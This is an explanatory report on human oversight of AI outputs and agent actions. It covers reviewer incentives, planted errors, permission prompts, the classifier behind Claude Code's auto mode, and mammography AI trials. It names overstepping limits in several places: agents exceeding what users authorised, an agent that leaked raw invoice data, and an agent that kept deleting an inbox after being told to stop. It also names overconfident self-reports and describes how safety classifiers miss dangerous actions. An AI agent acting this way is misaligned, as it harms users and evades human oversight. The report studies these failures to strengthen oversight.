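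The bonus has to be at least $1.33 per invoice if the clerk works on the review queue (where *e* is 0.2), $5.33 if the clerk reads every invoice, and $21.33 if the clerk reads only auto-accepted ones. The minimum bonus doubles each time the error rate halves, and the company pays it on almost every invoice whether or not anyone checked.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that under any scheme that pays workers only for the accuracy of the final answers, the cost of getting a given level of effort from them grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. Random spot checks don't help, because the AI gets nearly all of those cases right. The proof assumes that workers care only about pay and effort, and that pay can't be negative. Workers who take pride in the work or fear dismissal might keep checking for less pay.

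Bastani and Cachon's argument implies that some employers would do better to delay using a reliable AI, let it work alone, or choose a less reliable one. It also gives a reason to route cases, because oversight costs less when people can use a good confidence score to see where the AI is likely to fail. In the example, routing cuts the necessary bonus from $5.33 to $1.33. But routing doesn't motivate anyone to look for confident errors, which would cost the most to find.

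Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying people to catch them. If 5% of a clerk's invoices contain a planted error, a bonus of $5.33 for each one caught makes checking worthwhile, because 0.05 × 0.75 × $5.33 = $0.20. The bonuses cost the company about 20 cents per invoice no matter how accurate the model becomes. The scheme works only if clerks can't tell planted errors from real ones.

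### Planted errors

Airport security already uses planted errors, though mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance. Software called Threat Image Projection adds fake guns and explosives to X-ray images of travellers' bags, and notifies screeners as soon as they spot one that it was not real.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. In one experiment, 32 students looked for a T or an O among Ls and Qs. Planted targets, each followed by feedback, raised the share of real targets they found from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms. Another experiment suggested that the gain came from making targets seem more common, not from the feedback alone.

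The planted targets had to resemble the real ones to help. When every planted target was the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. Clerks who see only planted errors with swapped digits might therefore get no better at noticing an old balance. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's past mistakes, which look natural, but a company can reuse only the mistakes that someone has found.

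Planting also takes up reviewers' time. Becker and colleagues added 50 planted targets to 150 ordinary displays in their two-letter design. The same ratio would add about 670 invoices a day to the company's queue, where errors are already common. Planting makes more sense in a random audit of auto-accepted invoices, where adding about 190 planted errors to 800 invoices would raise the share of errors from 1.25% to 20%.

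The evidence that planting targets works is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the low-prevalence effect. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and they also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues tried such bursts again and found that detection increased but false alarms did not. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people read each mammogram.

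### Breaks, rewards and second readers

Mackworth's results led to rules that limit how long people work without a break. Airport screeners in many countries stop every 20 to 30 minutes, and guidance for British cervical screening laboratories called for breaks every 10 to 15 minutes. Such rules suit live monitoring better than self-paced work. The mammogram experts raised the most false alarms just after a break, and more after a long break than a short one. Forced breaks could therefore increase a clerk's wrong overrides without helping the clerk catch more errors. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting experts choose how long their sessions last.

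Rewards can help, but they have drawbacks. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when some targets earned more than others, although how often a target appeared mattered more than its reward. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) tested bonuses that gave people more reason to check an AI's recommendations. With the bonuses, people and AI together performed better, but people completed fewer tasks. The bonuses could also lead people to reject advice from an AI that outperformed them.

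Simpler ways of making people look harder have mostly failed. Becker and colleagues list experiments in which researchers forced people to wait before answering, showed them which parts of an image they had not yet looked at, or recorded them on video. None of these reduced the low-prevalence effect. A five-second delay on a company's "approve" button is therefore unlikely to help much.

The tendency to miss rare targets more often did disappear when researchers asked people which item looked most like the target, instead of whether a target was there. But it returned when people then had to decide whether the item they had picked was a target. Clerks would avoid that second decision for most invoices under the untested arrangement described earlier, in which they type the amount without seeing the model's reading.

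One experiment found that working in pairs reduced the low-prevalence effect, but another found that it did not. How the company divides the work between two clerks may matter. The first clerk approves 1,680 invoices in the queue, and 100 of those are wrong. A second clerk who read only the approved invoices would see errors in 6% of cases instead of 20%, and would know that a colleague had already approved them. If both clerks read the whole queue independently, the second would read only 320 more invoices and would see errors as often as the first.

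## What happens when AI agents decide which actions a person sees?

An AI agent can do damage before it has a finished output to review. If a model misreads an invoice, a clerk can correct the amount before the company pays, but the correction may come too late if an agent has already paid the wrong account or deleted a supplier's records. Some effects also never show up in the final result. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that this can happen with coding agents, which run commands and open files while they write code.

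People therefore have to judge actions while the task is under way, usually through a *permission prompt*, a message that describes the next action and lets the user allow or refuse it. The agent stops until the user answers, so a prompt that appears after the user has left for the evening can delay the work until morning. Even a user who stays at the desk may not keep up. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents produce steps faster than people can meaningfully review them.

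Developers can make the agent ask a person about every action, let it ask only when it is unsure, or have a separate classifier block risky actions or send them to a person. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Microsoft's view that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to people.

### What a permission prompt leaves out

A permission prompt shows one step of a task, which may look harmless without the steps before it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor, and the request doesn't show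 what the file contains.

The researchers asked each of 80 volunteers to allow or refuse 12 proposed actions, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
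| The details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show what the action would do | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

More information helped, but the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. The best prompt also took twice as long to read as the shortest one. At these speeds, a user would need about 27 minutes to answer 100 of the shortest prompts and 55 minutes to answer 100 of the best ones. Even with the best prompts, the user would still approve about a quarter of the unsafe actions.

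### Asking about every action

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of permission prompts. Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs code on a developer's computer. In its auto mode, a classifier checks actions in place of the user.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which the software never ran even if the tester approved it. Testers refused the command in 143 sessions (13.6%). The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

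Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop resembles a vigilance decrement, although the testers may also have learned from dozens of harmless prompts that they seldom needed to refuse. Anthropic does not report whether it randomised when the dangerous command appeared, so the testers who saw it late may have differed from the others.

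The classifier blocked 800 commands that people approved, and people blocked six that the classifier allowed. These counts are enough to calculate how other review arrangements would have performed.

| Who decides | Dangerous commands stopped, out of 1,053 |
|---|---|
| The person alone | 143 (13.6%) |
| The classifier alone | 937 (89.0%) |
| Either one can block | 943 (89.6%) |
| The classifier flags a command and the person decides | 137 (13.0%) |

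Having people check every action in addition to the classifier would have added almost nothing. The last row assumes that people would treat a flagged command like any other prompt. They would probably take more care if prompts were rare and came with a warning, but a classifier that only flags actions for people to review still depends on their catch rate.

The study has several weaknesses. The testers were not working on their own code, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them, and developers protecting their own projects might review commands more carefully. The comparison covers only dangerous commands. A tester who refused every prompt would have scored 100%, so a fair comparison also needs the rate at which each side stops safe commands. Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, published the results to support a change to the product.

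Its data from real use suggest the same thing but are harder to interpret. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most prompts concern safe, routine commands, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off, which suggests that many users don't think constant prompts are worth answering.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each one. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in their tasks or habits. The percentages also don't measure how often harm occurs across all sessions, because the comparison included only flagged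 ones.

### Letting a classifier decide

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, some actions skip the classifier, including those that only read information and some routine edits. The rest go through a fast yes-or-no filter that errs towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the classifier reasons at more length before deciding. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but mistaken justification can't affect its decision.

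When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. The software stops and prompts a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A person may therefore never see some of the actions the classifier blocked, or the many it allowed.

| Test | Fast filter alone | Full classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Safe actions blocked, from 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff's agents | 8.5% | 0.4% |
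| Dangerous actions missed, from 52 real cases in which an agent went too far | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions missed, from 1,000 artificial attempts to send out private data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% figure comes from 52 cases, so the true rate for similar actions could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks for a piece of work to be tidied up has not agreed to have its history erased.

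Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and ten of them are dangerous. With a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false-alarm rate, the classifier would stop about eight of the ten, along with about 40 safe actions. If the software sent all of these to a person, about one prompt in six would be for a dangerous action, compared with one in 1,000 if the agent asked about everything. This should make it easier for the person to take each prompt seriously, but about two dangerous actions would go ahead without anyone reviewing them.

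The miss rate can be much higher when the user's instructions are ambiguous. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the limits on what the agent could do were not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of those that exceeded the user's authorisation. More than a third of the actions skipped the classifier, but even among the 160 it checked, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

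Ji and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases and do not think their result contradicts Anthropic's figures from ordinary use. The test also dates from April, before Anthropic strengthened the classifier. After the safety company Apollo Research attacked the classifier with artificial examples, Anthropic gave it more information about the files and systems it was protecting, and its miss rate on such attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Nobody has published a repeat of the test on ambiguous requests with the newer version. Both sets of results suggest that the classifier is better at recognising dangerous commands than at judging what a user has agreed to.

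*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment on what people do with the actions a classifier sends them. In it, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Some participants had to allow or refuse every action. For others, the classifier allowed eight actions and sent the person the other ten, including all seven that went beyond the task.

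The model sent every error to people for review, but they still approved many of them. They blocked 53.9% of the seven unwanted actions when they saw ten prompts and 59.6% when they saw 18, a difference that could be chance. Showing fewer prompts made errors a larger share of the queue but did not noticeably raise the catch rate. Both rates are far above the 13.6% in Anthropic's study, perhaps because the session was short, the prompts used plain language and unwanted actions were common.

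A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" rather than "allow" or "never" for 81% of the rules. They approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions that the agent asked about, and blocked only about 40% of all unwanted actions. Yan added participants to this group after random assignment ended, so its comparison with the other groups is less reliable.

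Auto mode had nevertheless become the default for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan by 12 November 2026, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Letting the agent ask

An agent that asks only when it needs to could save people from most prompts. Under Chow's rule, it should ask when the expected loss from acting on a misunderstanding exceeds the cost of a question, including the delay, provided the answer would settle the matter. Suppose a question costs $1 and the agent is 90% sure what the user wants. If the action is a draft email that would take $2 of someone's time to fix, the expected loss is 20 cents and the agent should go ahead. If the action is an unrecoverable $5,000 payment, the expected loss is $500 and the agent should ask. It should ask about that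 payment even when it is 99.9% sure, because the expected loss is still $5.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an agent that weighs questions in this way and allows for the chance that the user will correct a mistake afterwards. In one test, it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences. An agent trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The new method also did about 6% better than asking every time.

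The rule requires a good estimate of the chance that the agent is right, and agents have been poor at predicting their own success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. A second copy of each model estimated the chance of success, either before the work began or after reading the finished code.

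| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate after the work | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Reading the finished code did not improve the ranking. The estimates made before the work were slightly better, though the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code led the models to give higher estimates. If a company had accepted all work with an estimate of at least 0.7 without reading it, it would have accepted 72% of the failures, so the share of errors routed to reviewers would have been 28%.

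Telling the models to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the code was correct, raised that share to 55%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the new instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad work by about the same amount, so more good work went to people as well. For the other two models, the estimates fell further on failed tasks than on successful ones, but there were too few tasks to rule out chance.

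The agents' confidence estimates during the work were no more useful. They fell as the tasks went on in 97% of Claude's attempts and 71% of GPT's, but by similar amounts whether the attempt succeeded or failed. An agent that asked for help whenever its confidence dropped would therefore interrupt people about as often in attempts that would succeed as in those that would fail. All three developers have since released stronger models, so these figures may be out of date.

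According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code pauses for clarification on the most complex tasks more than twice as often as people interrupt it. New users let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so in more than 40%, but experienced users also interrupt more often. Anthropic cautions that the default setting at the time required approval for each action, so some of the increase may reflect users changing the settings to suit their preferences.

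Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* reports that Claude checks in roughly twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while user interruptions rise only slightly. More questions on harder tasks are a good sign, but the counts don't include the necessary questions Claude failed to ask. To measure those, someone would have to review the actions Claude took without asking.

A user also can't rely on an agent to follow an instruction to ask first. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) points out that software enforces some checkpoints, while others exist only as written instructions. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

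### Does training discourage questions?

Training that rewards finished tasks could teach agents not to ask users questions. Suppose an agent earns 1 point if its work passes the tests and 0 otherwise, and nobody is available to answer questions. If it has a 30% chance of guessing what the user wants, it earns 0.3 points on average by going ahead and nothing by stopping to ask. The incentive is the same as in an exam that gives no credit for "I don't know". Tests that check only the final result also don't penalize damage the agent causes along the way.

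The incentive changes if someone answers the model's questions during training. If an answer raises the chance of success to 90%, asking earns 0.9 points on average, while guessing earns 0.3. Rewarding finished tasks therefore discourages questions mainly when they go unanswered or use up a limited number of steps.

*AgentAbstain* (2026) cites one test in which ten language models all asked too few clarifying questions, and the problem got worse as conversations went on. In another test, agents tended to make up missing details instead of asking for them. The incentive would produce this behavior, but neither result shows that it was the cause. Testing that would require training the same model with and without answered questions and comparing how often it asks.

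Developers can also train a model to check in with users more often. Anthropic puts Claude in ambiguous situations during training and rewards it for pausing. It presents Claude's higher rate of check-ins on complex tasks as a sign of this training's effect, but gives no figures for a model without the training. Training can also make an agent ask too many questions, as the specially trained agent did in the test of users' preferences, with worse results.

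Mitchell and colleagues worry that careless approvals of agents' actions could teach later models that those actions were right, because developers may use people's responses to agents as training data. They present this feedback loop as a possibility and do not report observing it.

### Defects that nothing flags

An agent has no obvious reason to ask for help when its work passes the available tests. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied how people handle such work by having 36 participants each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the tests fail, and in two it had a *silent defect*, which the tests did not catch. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

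In one task, the agent wrote code that totaled a customer's charges but ignored refunds. A participant could expose the defect by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. They did some extra checking in 65 of the 71 cases, but often they only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code. In 35 cases they produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they did not realise what it meant. For 34 of the 43 defects they failed to fix, participants rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers how sure they were would not have identified most of the bad work.

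Skill and time spent were better predictors of whether participants found a defect. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failing tests, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and some defects were much harder to find than others, so the contrast may be exaggerated. The defects were planted in small tasks, and real ones may be easier or harder to spot.

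An agent that asked for review only when its tests failed would have sent people the visible defects and none of the silent ones. Silent defects are the equivalent of confident errors in this kind of work, and people missed most of them even when they had the code in front of them.

### Approving plans instead of steps

Claude Code can also show the user a whole plan before it starts. Users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts. In a survey for *Hedwig* (2026), a system that adjusts how much a coding agent does alone, 11 of 21 experienced users preferred check-ins at important milestones. Another two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected came up.

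People seem to engage more with plans, but rejecting a plan doesn't always mean catching an error. A user may reject a safe plan because another approach would be quicker. An agent may also fail to follow a good plan after the user approves it. In the example by Hossain and colleagues, the user could have approved a plan to send the auditor summary totals, and the agent could still have attached the raw rows.

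An agent may influence the main decision before a person sees its plan. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns that approval prompts can arrive after the meaningful choice. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a trial in which 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly assigned which option the agent would favour on a judgement call, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. If each option was equally likely to be favoured, analysts who ignored the agent would have matched it at most half the time.

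## What error rates have real systems produced?

An organisation may never find out which unread outputs were wrong. Breast screening gives better evidence than most uses of AI, because many cancers that radiologists miss cause symptoms later. An *interval cancer* is one diagnosed after a clear mammogram and before the next screening. Screening programmes have also run large studies in which software influenced how closely people looked at each scan.

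The most serious error in screening is to pass a scan as normal when the woman has cancer. The opposite error is to *recall* a healthy woman, that is, to ask her back for more tests. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, are an imperfect count of missed cancers. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) cites retrospective studies in which only 20% to 30% of interval cancers had looked highly suspicious on the earlier mammogram. Other missed cancers are found only at the next screening, or never.

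### MASAI: one reader instead of two

European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read each mammogram. The MASAI trial in Sweden tested whether one radiologist with AI support could safely be enough for most women. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to ordinary double reading.

In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 to 10, they looked at the scan first without help and then with the program's marks on suspicious areas. They rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read.

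At least one person read every scan in the AI group, however low its score. MASAI therefore tests whether one reader is enough for most scans, but not whether a clinic can safely leave any scan unread.

The final results come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The counts of readings and recalls come from an earlier report on the same women, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025).

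| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of known cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower in the AI group, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher, so AI-supported screening met their standard. A difference of this size could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.41), so the trial doesn't establish that AI reduced interval cancers, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the 12% as a reduction caused by AI. The AI group also had fewer large interval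 cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the aggressive subtypes (43 against 59), but these differences could also be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that radiologists did 44% fewer readings without a large rise in interval cancers.

The gain in sensitivity is better established, but it came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. The AI group had 76 more screen-detected cancers and only 11 fewer interval cancers. Doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group. The groups were randomly assigned and nearly equal in size, so they should have started with about the same number of cancers, and many of the extra 65 probably have undiagnosed counterparts in the control group. If so, double reading found about 63% of the cancers present, not 73.8%.

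Some of those undiagnosed cancers will turn up at the next screening, and some might never have caused any harm. Finding the harmless ones leads to unnecessary treatment, so a higher detection rate does not always mean a lower error rate. This mostly concerns *in situ* cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue. Hernstrom and colleagues report that 23 of the 76 extra cancers were in situ and the other 53 were invasive.

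The trial used one AI system and one make of mammography machine, and most of its 16 radiologists were experienced. Only those with more than two years' experience could read scans alone. According to ecancer, Gommers said the results do not support replacing radiologists, because at least one radiologist must still read each scan.

### Cancers in MASAI's low-risk scans

Lång and colleagues break down the cancers by risk score for the first 39,996 women in the AI group. The table excludes 306 of these women because the program failed to score them.

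| Risk score | Scans | Readers per scan | Cancers found | Scans per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

If nobody had read the scans with scores of 1 to 7, the radiologists would have avoided about two-thirds of their remaining readings. They would also have missed up to six of the 244 cancers found at screening, or 2.5%. Some of the six women may have reported a lump, which a clinic could follow up without anyone reading the scan. Among women whose scans had a single reader, about a quarter of the recalls were for symptoms the women had reported themselves.

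Those 30,464 scans may have contained more than six cancers, because six is only the number found by a single radiologist who knew that the program had rated the scan low-risk. The researchers wanted the ratings to influence radiologists, and expected fewer false alarms on low-risk scans and fewer missed cancers on high-risk ones. But a radiologist who expects no cancer may also overlook one, as the experiments on rare targets suggest.

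Retrospective studies give another reason for caution. Lång and colleagues cite two in which the version of the program used in MASAI gave its top score to 87% to 90% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45% of interval cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports the same pattern in Norway. Updating the software from version 1.7 to 2.1 raised the share of screen-detected cancers given the top score from 87.1% to 93.5%, but the share of interval cancers stayed at about 45%.

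Testing the score only on cancers that people found at screening would therefore make it look better than it is. MASAI's control group had 262 cancers found at screening and 93 interval cancers. At the Norwegian rates, the older version would give its top score to about 76% of all 355 cancers, and the newer version to about 81%. Part of this shortfall is unavoidable, because some interval cancers were not visible on the earlier scan.

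### PRAIM: a normal label and a safety net

The PRAIM study tested a different arrangement in Germany's national screening programme. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analysed the scans of 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists read every scan independently. If either found it suspicious, a group of radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman.

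The software, from the German company Vara, had two thresholds. It labelled the lowest-scoring 57% of scans "normal". For the most suspicious 1.5%, it provided a *safety net*. The radiologist first read the scan without help. If the radiologist judged it normal, the software marked the suspicious area and displayed an alert with a prompt to look again. The remaining scans had neither a label nor an alert.

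Radiologists decided for each scan whether to use Vara's viewer or their usual software. A scan belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two readers used Vara's viewer. Some radiologists checked the list of labels, read the "normal" scans in Vara's viewer and switched to their usual software for the rest, so the control group contained more suspicious scans.

The researchers had not expected this and had to change their analysis to adjust for the pair of readers and the label. They gave the most weight to scans that were about equally likely to end up in either group.

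| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% |

The adjustment more than doubled the estimated gain in detection and turned an estimated rise in recalls into a slight fall, so the result depends heavily on it. Several other adjustments gave similar results. As a check, the researchers also replaced the AI with a placebo that should have had no effect. The estimated effect was 0.8%, but its confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the bias could still be sizeable.

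The safety net provides evidence that doesn't depend on the adjustment. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their judgement after 1,077 of them. These changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. The diagnoses amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, close to the adjusted gain of 1.0. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the other radiologist might have caught some of them.

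More than half of the extra cancers were in situ. The adjusted rate of in situ cancers rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. The adjusted rate of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, which could be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers might therefore never have needed treatment.

Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts. Nobody knows yet how many of those women had cancer, so the alerts' catch rate is unknown. PRAIM shows how many cancers screening found, but it can't show how many screening missed until the researchers check for later cancers, which they plan to do after two to three years of follow-up.

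*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, the GEMINI study, describes a similar safety net that operates after the ordinary readers have finished. If the ordinary readers had cleared a scan but the AI recommended a recall, two or three senior readers re-examined it. This can catch human errors, but it adds to the reading workload instead of reducing it.

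### Did the normal label make radiologists less careful?

Radiologists in PRAIM could overrule the software's "normal" label. The researchers also ran the software on control-group scans but didn't show the result in the radiologists' usual viewer, so the two groups can be roughly compared.

| Scans the software classed as normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
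| Sent for discussion | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Women recalled | 1,905 | 1,162 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

The AI group's radiologists found 20 cancers, but they would have found about 36 at the control group's rate. The label may have made them overlook some, but the difference could also be due to chance or to the radiologists choosing which scans to read with the label. They sent a slightly larger share of these scans for discussion than the control group did, which suggests that they weren't simply approving them.

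The median reading time was 16 seconds for a scan labelled normal and 30 seconds for one with no label or alert. The researchers could measure times only in Vara's viewer, so they can't tell how much of the difference came from the label and how much from clearly normal scans being easier to read.

### What if nobody reads the normal scans?

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if radiologists had not read the scans the software labelled normal. They would have read 56.7% fewer scans. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, compared with 17.6% when radiologists read every scan, and recalls would have been 15.0% lower.

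The loss is small because radiologists found few cancers in those scans. In the AI group, they recalled 95 women for every cancer they found among scans labeled normal, compared with about six among the other scans. Reading the scans labeled normal led to 20 correct diagnoses and 1,885 false alarms.

Leaving the normal scans unread slightly lowered detection, so it does not explain the gain over the control group. The calculation still includes the safety net, which helped find cancers in the scans that people did read.

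The calculation also leaves out cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed. Across both groups, radiologists found 45 cancers in the 262,055 scans that the software classed as normal, or one in about 5,800, so the label's selective risk is at least that high. The calculation also assumes that radiologists would read the remaining scans as they did before, but cancer would be about 2.4 times as common in that smaller queue, which might make them more alert.

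Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, describes a prospective Spanish study of 31,301 women. The AI strategy treated scans as normal, without a radiologist reading them, if Transpara classed them as low-risk. Two radiologists with AI support read the rest. Their workload was 63.6% lower than with ordinary double reading. The strategy found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.3, but the recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, or about seven extra recalls for each extra cancer found.

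The results depended on the type of scan. With ordinary digital mammograms, the cancer detection rate rose by 1.6 per 1,000 and the recall rate by 1.3 percentage points. With tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image, neither rate changed much, though the workload fell by 65.5%.

The rise in detection was statistically significant (*p* < 0.001). If each strategy had covered a separate half of the women, the difference would have been only about 16 cancers, too few to produce that p-value. The researchers therefore probably applied both strategies to the same women. In that case, two radiologists also read the low-risk scans under the ordinary strategy, so the study could reveal cancers that the software missed and people found. Finding cancers that both strategies missed would require following the women for longer.

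Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, compared AI with two radiologists on the same scans. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the field, AI alone found 2% fewer cancers than the two radiologists, with a confidence interval from 7% fewer to 4% more. AI paired with one radiologist found 4% more. Both results met the trial's standard for being no worse than two radiologists, but they also don't measure how many cancers were diagnosed later.

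### Simulated deferral

Before PRAIM, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, tested an earlier version of Vara's approach on stored scans. They used the software's decision wherever it was confident, and otherwise the decision one radiologist had recorded at the time. The table shows results for scans from two sites that supplied no training data. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whose scans the reader or system passed as normal.

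| Who decides | Scans correctly cleared by software | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | None | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Software if confident, otherwise a radiologist | 44.5% | 91.0% | 93.3% |
| The same, with a looser threshold for "normal" | 63.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
| The same, with the loosest threshold | 73.8% | 88.3% | 95.2% |
| Software alone | 91.3% | 84.6% | 91.3% |

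The software was less accurate than a radiologist across all the scans but more accurate on those where it was confident. Dividing the scans between the two according to the software's confidence therefore gave better results than using either alone. As the software cleared more scans, the combined system raised fewer false alarms but missed more cancers.

Leibig and colleagues assumed in their simulation that radiologists would accept every normal label and every safety-net alert. In PRAIM, radiologists rejected 52% of the alerts they saw. Rejecting false alerts improves specificity, but when a radiologist rejects a correct one, a cancer that the simulation counted as found is missed. Leibig and colleagues acknowledge that only a prospective study can show how people respond to the software. Vara funded the work and employed several of the researchers.

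PRAIM supports one of the simulation's predictions. The researchers had set the middle threshold so that about 3% of known cancers would fall below it. In PRAIM, which used newer software and labelled a smaller share of scans normal, 1.6% of the cancers that screening found had been labelled normal. Neither figure includes interval cancers.

CoDoC (Google DeepMind, 2023) is a learning-to-defer system for medical images. In a test on stored British mammograms, it reduced false positives by 25% compared with double reading, without raising the rate of missed cancers. It would also have cut clinicians' workload by 66%. On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, it cut false positives by 5% to 15% without missing more cases for three of the five commercial AI systems tested.

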